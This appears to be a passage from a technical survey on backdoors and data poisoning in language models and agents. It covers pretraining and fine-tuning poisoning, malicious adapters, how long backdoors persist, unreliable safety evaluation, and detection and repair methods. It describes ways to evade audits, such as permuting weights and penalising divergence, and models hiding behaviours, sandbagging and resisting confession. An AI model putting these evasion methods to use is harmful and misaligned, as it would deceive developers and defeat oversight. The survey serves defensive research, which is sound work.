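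A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor still made the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program.

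When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur on the victim's own machine, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to insert into the agent's input, even the largest agent reached only 10.5%.

Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more dependable than it is. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, then

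chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)³²

A q of 8% is enough to give 93%, but the measure still makes sense for an agent that may meet the trigger many times. The attack also used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 250 documents contained. At the lowest poisoning rate tested, about 500,000 tokens, the attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero. The results give less reason to expect that clean training will remove whatever a model picked up from the web, and the risk rose with size across the three models.

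Experiments on fine-tuning data gave much less consistent results. Li and colleagues ran several published attacks under one set-up, on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion weights. One attack used a topic as its trigger. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the models inserted a harmless line of code into 64–72% of answers on that topic, and almost never into other answers. The same method was meant to make the models negative about a politician, but about 70% of their answers were positive. The researchers suggest this may be partly because they used a newer model to write the poisoned examples. An attack without a trigger, which aimed to insert a brand name into ordinary answers, succeeded in at most 7.4% of them, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

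A backdoor planted in one language can spread to others, but Li and colleagues did not reproduce this effect in small models. In the original study, poisoning one or two languages activated the behaviour in more than ten others, with success rates generally above 90% on BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues got 0% in all 24 of their cross-language tests. Small models may represent languages too separately for the backdoor to transfer. However, the backdoor sometimes barely worked even in the poisoned language, which left little to transfer. For one Llama model trained on poisoned English data, the success rate in English was at most 1%. These results don't show that larger models are safe.

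Poisoned preference data can also change what a model writes less than it changes the model's preferences on the training pairs. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), an attacker supplied 10% of the answer pairs used for preference training. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B preferred the attacker's answer in 99.6% of those pairs, up from 1.3%, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers it wrote to new prompts.

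Developers often train agents on recordings of other agents at work, and attackers can tamper with these recordings. Li and colleagues describe research by Boisvert and colleagues in which tampering with a tiny fraction of the recordings planted a backdoor and also improved the agent's performance. A developer could easily take that improvement as a sign that training had gone well.

### Altered weights

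An attacker who publishes a model, or tampers with one before a developer downloads it, can change the weights directly. One such method, BadEdit, plants a backdoor using only about 15 examples. The BadEdit paper reports that the attack had high success rates on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B and that the backdoor survived later fine-tuning.

The editing attack mostly failed on newer models. Li and colleagues tried it on six combinations of model and task. The attack success rate was 40%, 20.7% and 10.9% in three of them, and below 2% in the rest. They suggest that deeper networks dilute a small local edit. This was a rough test because some of the edited models could hardly do the tasks. One scored 49.9% on a two-way classification, where guessing gives 50%. The 40% success rate came from a model with 32.3% accuracy on a four-way task, where guessing gives 25%.

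Another attack on the weights, EmbedX, alters the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. In the same set of experiments, on models of the same sizes, its success rate was 100% in all 18 configurations, while accuracy on normal inputs was 90–96%. BadEdit's failure is therefore evidence only against that editing method, and a developer can't assume that newer models resist tampering in general.

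Some tampered models become harmful only after a routine change. Li and colleagues describe a model that behaves normally when downloaded but becomes harmful after the developer fine-tunes it. In another attack, the harmful behaviour appears when the user compresses the model to run on smaller hardware. A developer who tested only the downloaded model would miss both attacks. Li and colleagues tested the fine-tuning attack only on models with up to 3 billion weights, and it worked much less well when the developer's task conflicted with the planted behaviour.

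Altered weights can also expose a developer's private data. In an attack called Privacy Backdoors, the attacker alters a model's weights so that, after a company fine-tunes it, outsiders can more easily find out whether a particular record was in the training set. They only need to query the fine-tuned model, which still performs its task normally. If a hospital fine-tuned the model, confirming that someone's record was in the data might reveal that the person was a patient.

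A developer can also inherit a weakness that nobody planted. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models keep some of their starting model's susceptibility to jailbreaks.

### Shared adapters

People share LoRA adapters without institutional review, as Li and colleagues note. In the LoRATK attack, someone trains one malicious adapter and combines it with useful adapters that other people have published. Combining them requires no further training and no access to the victim's data, so a single malicious adapter could end up in many popular downloads.

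Li and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model refused 98–99% of the jailbreak prompts before the attack and 9–10% afterwards. Its accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions fell by only about one percentage point, so a user who checked only that the adapter did its advertised job would probably not notice the drop in refusals.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had refused at most 2% of the test prompts before the attack, so the adapter had almost no safeguards to remove when it reached an even higher success rate of 95–96%. Success rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each model behaved before the attack.

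Adapters are easy to remove, which is a drawback for an attacker. A developer who detaches a malicious adapter gets the original model back, unless someone has merged the two and discarded the original. Scanning can catch some malicious adapters but not all. A company that has no record of where each adapter came from may not know which of its products are affected.

Some hidden triggers have a legitimate purpose. LoRA-FP, for example, uses one as a fingerprint so that an owner can show that a copied model is theirs. Like a malicious adapter, the fingerprint teaches the model a secret response and can move between models with the same architecture. A developer who finds a trigger therefore can't tell from its presence alone why it is there.

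### Hosted fine-tuning services

On a hosted fine-tuning service, the attacker is usually the customer. The attack gives the attacker a private model to misuse and doesn't change other customers' models. To harm another company's product, the attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the data that company uploads, for instance by supplying some of it.

In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in fees. That was the 2023 price for a model that is now old, and it covers only the final training run, not the researchers' time, though it is often quoted as the cost of an attack.

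Providers now check both the training data and the trained model. Microsoft automatically screens training files and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI runs similar checks, which can also block honest customers. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that OpenAI had blocked a training file as unsafe although its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer found that a model failed the checks although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI has since made a change to prevent this.

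OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. The closure will end the kind of access that Qi and colleagues used, but anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

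The checks on the remaining hosted services can fail. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dataset can look innocuous and that a model can pass its evaluation while hiding dangerous behaviour behind a trigger. Li and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-4 by Halawi and colleagues that defeated a combination of data screening, safety examples added to the training data, tests after training and output filters. The attack needed a lot of extra computation, and providers could quickly learn to recognise it.

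Li and colleagues also reproduced an attack that uses only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. On their own copies of open models, it reduced refusals from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Data screening would probably miss this attack too, but a provider that tests refusals after training should notice a drop this large.

Even the information a fine-tuning service returns during training can help an attacker. Labunets and colleagues used the loss values from Google's fine-tuning service to develop prompt injections against Gemini models. Google responded by limiting how small a learning rate and batch size customers could choose. This made the attack harder but also took useful controls away from ordinary developers.

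### Whether a backdoor survives later training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training means finding inputs that produce bad behaviour and training the model to respond properly. The backdoors could survive all three methods. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

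*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce this with Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, the models always repeated a hostile phrase instead of answering. The researchers tried to remove this behavior by training the models further, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

In the results table, "with reasoning" means that a model wrote out its reasoning before giving each example answer, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

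| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

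The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates, so the cleaning had not fully removed it. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the cleaning and returned later. The cleaning also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. However, training on ordinary answers removed the backdoors from several sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability.

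The original study found that training with reasoning made backdoors more durable, but the replication found the opposite. The researchers conclude that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than the original suggested. An attacker would also struggle to predict which backdoors will last.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to normal business practice, in which a developer builds a coding agent on a starting model that someone has tampered with. When the agent met the trigger in code, it issued a command to send a file of credentials to the attacker. Before the developer's training, three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, did this every time. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, the rates fell to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left them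 at 7%, 20% and 8%.

The researchers also showed that an attacker can prepare a model to withstand this training. With extra work before release, and without seeing the developer's data, they raised the final rates to 22%, 76% and 36%. But tampering had badly damaged the largest model. The original solved 33.7% of a set of software problems, while the prepared version solved 5.3%. A developer who compared the download with the original's results would have good reason to reject it. The same check would not have exposed the tampering in the smaller models, because their originals had solved none of the problems.

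Trying to repair a backdoored model can also make the backdoor worse. Li and colleagues planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then trained the models on 50 examples of refusals. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The base version of that Llama model had complied with 10% of harmful requests without the trigger before the repair, and afterward it complied with all of them, with or without the trigger.

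### Why a dependable backdoor is harder

Planting a backdoor can be cheap because the model has to learn only one link, and clean data seldom contain the trigger, so they offer few examples that contradict it. Later training can still weaken the link, because it changes weights that the backdoor also uses. Zhan and colleagues describe this with a standard approximation. If L is the backdoor's loss (lower means a stronger backdoor), then after one update on clean data

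new L ≈ old L − η (b · c)

Here η is the learning rate, b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and c is the gradient of the loss on the developer's task. Training on the task strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. The attacker controls how strong the backdoor is at release, but the developer chooses the data that determine c. The attacker can guess what kind of data a coding company will use, but can't be sure how thousands of updates will add up.

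Adding more poisoned examples makes a backdoor more likely to work but can also make it easier to notice. Li and colleagues tried to make five models run a malicious command when they saw a trigger. With 156 poisoned and 156 clean examples, all five ran it every time they saw the trigger, but four also ran it on 70–100% of normal prompts, which any user would soon notice. With 31 poisoned examples and the same 156 clean ones, the smallest Llama model ran the command on 90% of triggered prompts and no normal ones, while the Qwen base model never ran it. An attacker who can only supply data and can't test the finished model can't predict which result they will get.

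An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-weight agent sent the credentials in only 2 of 100 cases after all of the developer's training. If each encounter with the trigger has an independent 2% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak over 50 encounters is 64%. An attacker who wants a single password from a busy coding agent could therefore wait for a leak, although the rate is too low for an attack that must work at a particular moment.

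## Why the weaknesses are hard to find by testing

Developers usually test a fine-tuned model's safety by comparing its attack success rate, as scored by a safety judge, with that of the starting model. Two studies from Canada's National Research Council examined how reliable the results are, mostly in small open models fine-tuned on harmless data. Both found that seemingly unimportant details can change the conclusion.

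### The same training, different scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which set the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests.

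Changing only the seed could change the score a lot. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer who trains one model with a new safety measure and one without it could see a gap that large even if the measure has no effect.

A single model's score also varies, because chat models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. If zᵢ is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, then

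p(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

In the earlier example, where the model gave refusal a score of 5 and compliance a score of 3 in response to a harmful prompt, it complies 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 5% at 0.7. At zero it always takes the higher-scoring token, so it never complies. A developer who tests this prompt at zero sees only refusals, even though a user at 0.7 gets a harmful answer about once in 18 tries.

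Llama's average compliance was higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, whereas temperature had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped for Llama, so a team that tested only one Llama model could have reached the opposite conclusion. Results from repeated tests of the same model also generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for racist abuse, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one test and wrote the abuse in another. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating tests and running them at every setting that users can change.

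All the fine-tuned open models complied with harmful requests more than the originals did, so the loss of safety was not just noise. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions raised compliance much less. This suggests that the damage came mainly from new content or style in the data, not from the training process itself.

Hosted models are also hard to test because the provider's safeguards can interfere. GPT-4o-mini seemed to become safer after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards that the researchers could not see. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's questions asked for political persuasion. The researchers finished the test without those questions.

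### When the judge misreads an answer

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested models on 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks. Some of the training sets called for very short answers. ARC, a set of school science questions, requires a single letter, and BoolQ requires "true" or "false".

After training on ARC, Qwen3-8B's share of answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. These figures probably overstate the loss of safety. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were incoherent or just one letter long, and a reply such as "C" is harmless. Llama Guard probably mislabelled these replies because they were unlike the answers it was trained to classify.

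A simple formula shows how much this kind of error can matter. Let r be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = s r + f (1 − r)

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The measured rate of unsafe answers is then 6.7%. If fine-tuning makes the answers so odd that the judge flags 30% of the safe ones, the measured rate rises to 31.2%, although the model is no more dangerous.

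Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers to catch such cases. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. This would help test a model that answers only in letters, which could still choose a harmful option from a list.

Judges can also score the same coherent answer differently because they measure different things. SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model fulfilled the request, while Llama Guard detects harmful content. After further training, Llama-3.2-1B often had a lower rate of harmful answers but a higher rate of compliance. In Fraser and colleagues' study, a user asked for insults to use against a relative. The Llama model replied with a bland sentence about the economy and the Mistral model with a list of abuse, but the SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance.

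### Benchmarks and training time

The choice of test prompts can also determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on the benchmark SORRY-Bench, but more on prompts from another, BeaverTails. Disagreement among tests may therefore explain some of the mixed results in Khan and colleagues' study of 100 models.

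Test results also depend on when the developer tests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then recovered. By the fifth epoch, both models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen3-4B, which gave many harmful answers at the start, was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B gave more harmful answers on average. The last checkpoint was usually also the best at its task, so a developer would probably deploy that one.

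This is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning always harms safety. It also means that experiments that stop after one epoch, as Qi and colleagues' main benign runs did, may test the model when it is close to its least safe.

However, Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery, and harmfulness kept rising or stayed high through all five epochs. The later study used a learning rate ten times as high and smaller batches, so its models changed more in each epoch. It also mainly measured harmful content, while the earlier one measured compliance, and the Llama-3.2-1B result shows that these can move in opposite directions. Since nobody has explained the recovery, a developer shouldn't rely on extra training to restore safety.

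### How many tests are enough

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings, and tested the result after each of five epochs:

4 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 400 checkpoints

400 × 1,840 prompts = 736,000 answers

At one answer per second, this testing would take about eight and a half days. Repeating every training run with five seeds would bring the total to 3.68 million answers. Most developers test far less, so they need to know how much a small test can rule out.

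Suppose that a model fails on a share p of harmful prompts. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes 300, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model can pass all 300 test prompts and still have a failure rate of nearly 1%. If it receives 20,000 similar requests a month once deployed, it could fail on almost 200 of them. Lowering the upper limit of the estimated failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

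The limit is much looser for individual kinds of harm. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts for each of its 44 topics. A model that passes all ten prompts about fraud could still fail on up to 26% of requests about fraud. A bank that cares mostly about fraud would learn little from those ten prompts, even if the overall score looked precise.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten different requests. Attackers search for a prompt that works and then reuse it, so even a model with a very low failure rate on a benchmark may not be safe for long.

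### Conditions that a test never meets

The calculation can fail completely for a backdoor. A model may pass all 300 tests and still misbehave whenever a prompt contains the trigger, because none of the test prompts contained it. Testers can't try every possible trigger, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

*Diff Mining* (2026) says automated audits face the same difficulty, because a person or program must still choose the right situations to test. Behaviour that nobody planted as a backdoor can also be too rare to notice. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its users are women. Two methods compared its answers with the original model's on 1,000 real chat prompts. Both found genuine differences but missed the assumption, which rarely affected the answers to those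 prompts.

Even a test that contains the trigger can miss the backdoor. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoored agent makes a hidden tool call when the trigger appears, but the user gets the usual reply. A tester has to record the agent's actions as well as its replies.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Some methods try to find hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft, and *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests several searches on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests ways to compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to investigate, and *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing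 Agents* (2025) applies such agents to fine-tuning jobs on hosted services.

The table gives their main results. The researchers tested different models and defined success differently, so the detection rates don't form a ranking.

| Method | Access it needs | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's weights | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code | None among 13 clean models |
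| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights, and knowledge of the behaviour to look for | The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many ordinary jailbreaks |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The weights of both models | A word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No overall rate |
| Investigator agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat access, plus raw text completion for the best tool | The hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool | No rate, since every model had a hidden behaviour |
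| Fine-tuning auditor (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*) | The training data and both models | About 50% of attacks | 1% of harmless jobs |

### Scanning for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
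2. It collects fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment largely apart from the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain about its next words, or depart from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

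Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. The developer also doesn't need a clean copy of the model or advance knowledge of the trigger. But the final step used one check for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so finding a different kind of harm might require a new check.

Finding no false alarms among only 13 clean models is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. By the same calculation as before, the true rate could be as high as 21%, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms on a public hub with 10,000 clean models.

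The scanner still did better than two earlier ones on the same backdoored models. It identified ten of 12 Llama models whose backdoors produce a fixed reply, while ICLScan identified five, even though ICLScan requires a description of what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends treating the new scanner as "a single component" of a wider defence. The scanner can't check a model that is available only through an online service, and it may miss backdoors that don't produce a fixed reply. An attacker could also make the search harder by training a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

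Other methods provide clues rather than proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest for a model whose trigger was a marker containing "DEPLOYMENT". None of the phrases activated the backdoor, so an investigator would still have had to guess the rest of the trigger. The detector in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) looks for answers that differ in meaning from safe ones. Its evaluation used 40 answers from one model, half of them to prompts that contained the trigger. The detector may recognise a backdoor that has activated, but a tester would still have to activate it first.

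### Triggers and ordinary jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor the starting model. In their most successful search, they added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced that behaviour. This requires generating about 3.6 million answers per model.

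The researchers had also put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A defender who tried every token in the vocabulary would eventually reach a one-token trigger, but might never try the right phrase if the trigger were longer. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger from scratch all found jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger.

A candidate that makes the model comply with harmful prompts may not be the planted trigger. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens led the model to comply with at least 53% of the harmful prompts. In a backdoored version of Qwen3-4B, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by also measuring how each candidate affected the link between refusal and the model's weights, which separated most of the jailbreaks from the planted triggers.

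They suggest that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. Such a model needs attention, but harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so being easy to jailbreak doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. Some backdoors also have no special token to find. One of theirs made a model speak negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up, and a defender who didn't suspect that name would have no reason to test it.

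### Comparing a model with its starting model

A developer who has the starting model can look for what changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested three ways to do this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B:

- *Diff Mining* compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens in ordinary text, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often made more likely.
- A method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the models' average internal activations on ordinary text and translates the difference into words.
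- A weight comparison subtracts one model's weights from the other's and translates the main directions of change into words, without running either model on a prompt.

For each weight matrix, the last method calculates

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(starting)

With LoRA, the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights is the adapter's product BA. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list of words that the weight comparison produces. The best version of the comparison did this well, but the researchers scored it by looking for a word they already knew. A real investigator wouldn't know the word beforehand and would have to notice it among the others.

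Attackers can evade each method. One way is to penalise the model during training whenever it differs from the starting model on ordinary prompts. This pushed the telltale words far down the lists produced by comparing outputs and activations, but hardly affected the best weight comparison.

An attacker can hide a change from a weight comparison by reordering the model's internal units. Suppose a layer multiplies one unit's value by 2 and another's by 5, then adds the results. If the attacker swaps the units and their weights, the layer computes the same sum, but subtracting the old weights (2, 5) from the new ones (5, 2) gives (3, −3). Across a whole model, such false differences can hide the real change. The output and activation comparisons still worked after the reordering, but no single method withstood both forms of evasion.

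Evading detection can make a backdoor less effective. When Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty on ordinary prompts, backdoors that made answers negative still worked in many models, but those that removed refusals mostly failed. Their average success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty.

False alarms are also a problem, because fine-tuning changes a model whether or not someone has planted a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A method designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls, because they had learned to recognize the phrase even though it did nothing harmful. Anyone who compares a company's model with its starting model can likewise expect to find the company's own products and terminology.

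These comparisons also assume that the starting model is clean. If the starting model already has a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels it out. Customers of a hosted service usually can't compare weights because the provider keeps them.

### What auditors find

In an auditing exercise, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it. According to *AuditBench*, three of four human teams in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. In another exercise that year, auditors could not identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) through chat access alone.

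Auditors in such an exercise are less likely to raise a false alarm if the harmless models have no odd behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial round in which the auditors spent 40 person-hours on five models, three of them harmless. Those three had no odd behaviour, unlike the harmless models in the final round. Real fine-tuned models often have harmless quirks, so the final round was probably more realistic.

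Human exercises are expensive and hard to repeat, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. The researchers had trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right, whereas a company investigator would have to check all ten.

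With the most useful tool, another model wrote many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text instead of in the usual chat format. This worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing were much harder to audit. The agent's success rate on them averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

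Tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made results slightly worse on the models with stronger training against confession. One reason was that the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests, an internal tool revealed features related to such tests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is no longer among the strongest models, so a better agent might do more with the same tools.

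A provider of hosted fine-tuning has an advantage over these auditors because it can see the training data and both versions of the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* warns that attackers could still often evade its auditor. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% creates a lot of work if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are attacks. The auditor would catch about five and flag about 100 honest jobs, so only about one flagged job in 20 would be an attack.

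## Preventing and repairing the loss of safety

A developer can protect a model's safety by choosing the training data, constraining the training, changing the finished weights or intervening while the model runs. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library that can apply dozens of published defences and score them with the same tests. They argue that the defences a developer can use depend on the developer's access.

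| Defence | What the developer must have | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | The training data, usually with a set of safety examples | Scoring the candidate examples | Poor safety examples make the model worse |
| Constraining training | The training data and control of the training run | Hours of training | Success on one model doesn't carry over to another |
| Patching weights | The finished weights and usually two reference models | Seconds to minutes | Too strong a patch ruins the model |
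| Unlearning | The finished weights, with examples of what to forget and what to keep | Another training run | Light fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back |
| Steering | Control of the software that runs the model, and example prompts | Extra work whenever the model runs | The model refuses harmless requests |

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can often do little more than choose the data.

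### Choosing the training data

Developers often mix safety examples into the task data. Ten such examples were enough to restore refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that the wrong examples do harm. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on seven tasks, including school mathematics, coding and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from BeaverTails or Aegis, two public safety datasets. The table shows the average attack success rate over the seven tasks.

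| Training data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With selected BeaverTails examples | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With selected Aegis examples | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random BeaverTails examples nearly tripled Llama 3's rate. The researchers blame noisy examples in the dataset. Adding more examples made the model even less safe.

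Their selection method looks for refusals that the model doesn't already give. They first average the model's internal representations of 100 refusals, and separately those of 100 harmful answers. An answer's refusal score R is its similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second, averaged over all layers. Each candidate example then gets a priority:

priority = R(the dataset's safe answer) − R(the model's own answer)

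Suppose the dataset's answer scores 0.4. If the model's own answer scores 0.35, the example's priority is 0.05, because the model already refuses and the example adds little. If the model's answer scores −0.3, the priority is 0.7.

Random selection is a weak comparison because the method considers only refusals of harmful requests, while a random sample can include any example in the dataset. A simpler method that also keeps only such refusals, and spreads them evenly across types of harm, reached 27.9% for Llama 3 with BeaverTails and 6.0% with Aegis. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing bad examples. Selection also failed in some cases, such as Mistral after training on code, where the rate was 84.3% with selected BeaverTails examples and 81.9% with no safety data. In tests on the mathematics task, safer models generally refused more harmless requests too.

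A developer can also leave out risky task examples, which is the purpose of the scores in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, take a related approach. From a large pool, they select the examples that most improve the task without exceeding a budget for change elsewhere. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and Δ the change in the weights. F is the Fisher matrix described earlier, computed here on reference prompts where the model should keep behaving as before. The problem is to

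maximise −gᵀΔ, subject to ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and a limit on the length of Δ

Here ρ is the budget. When both limits bind, the best update is proportional to

−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number set by the limits. Suppose g is equally large in two directions, the reference behaviour has a sensitivity of 24 to one and 0 to the other, and α is 1. The best update then moves only one twenty-fifth as far in the sensitive direction. The method picks the examples whose combined effect comes closest to this update.

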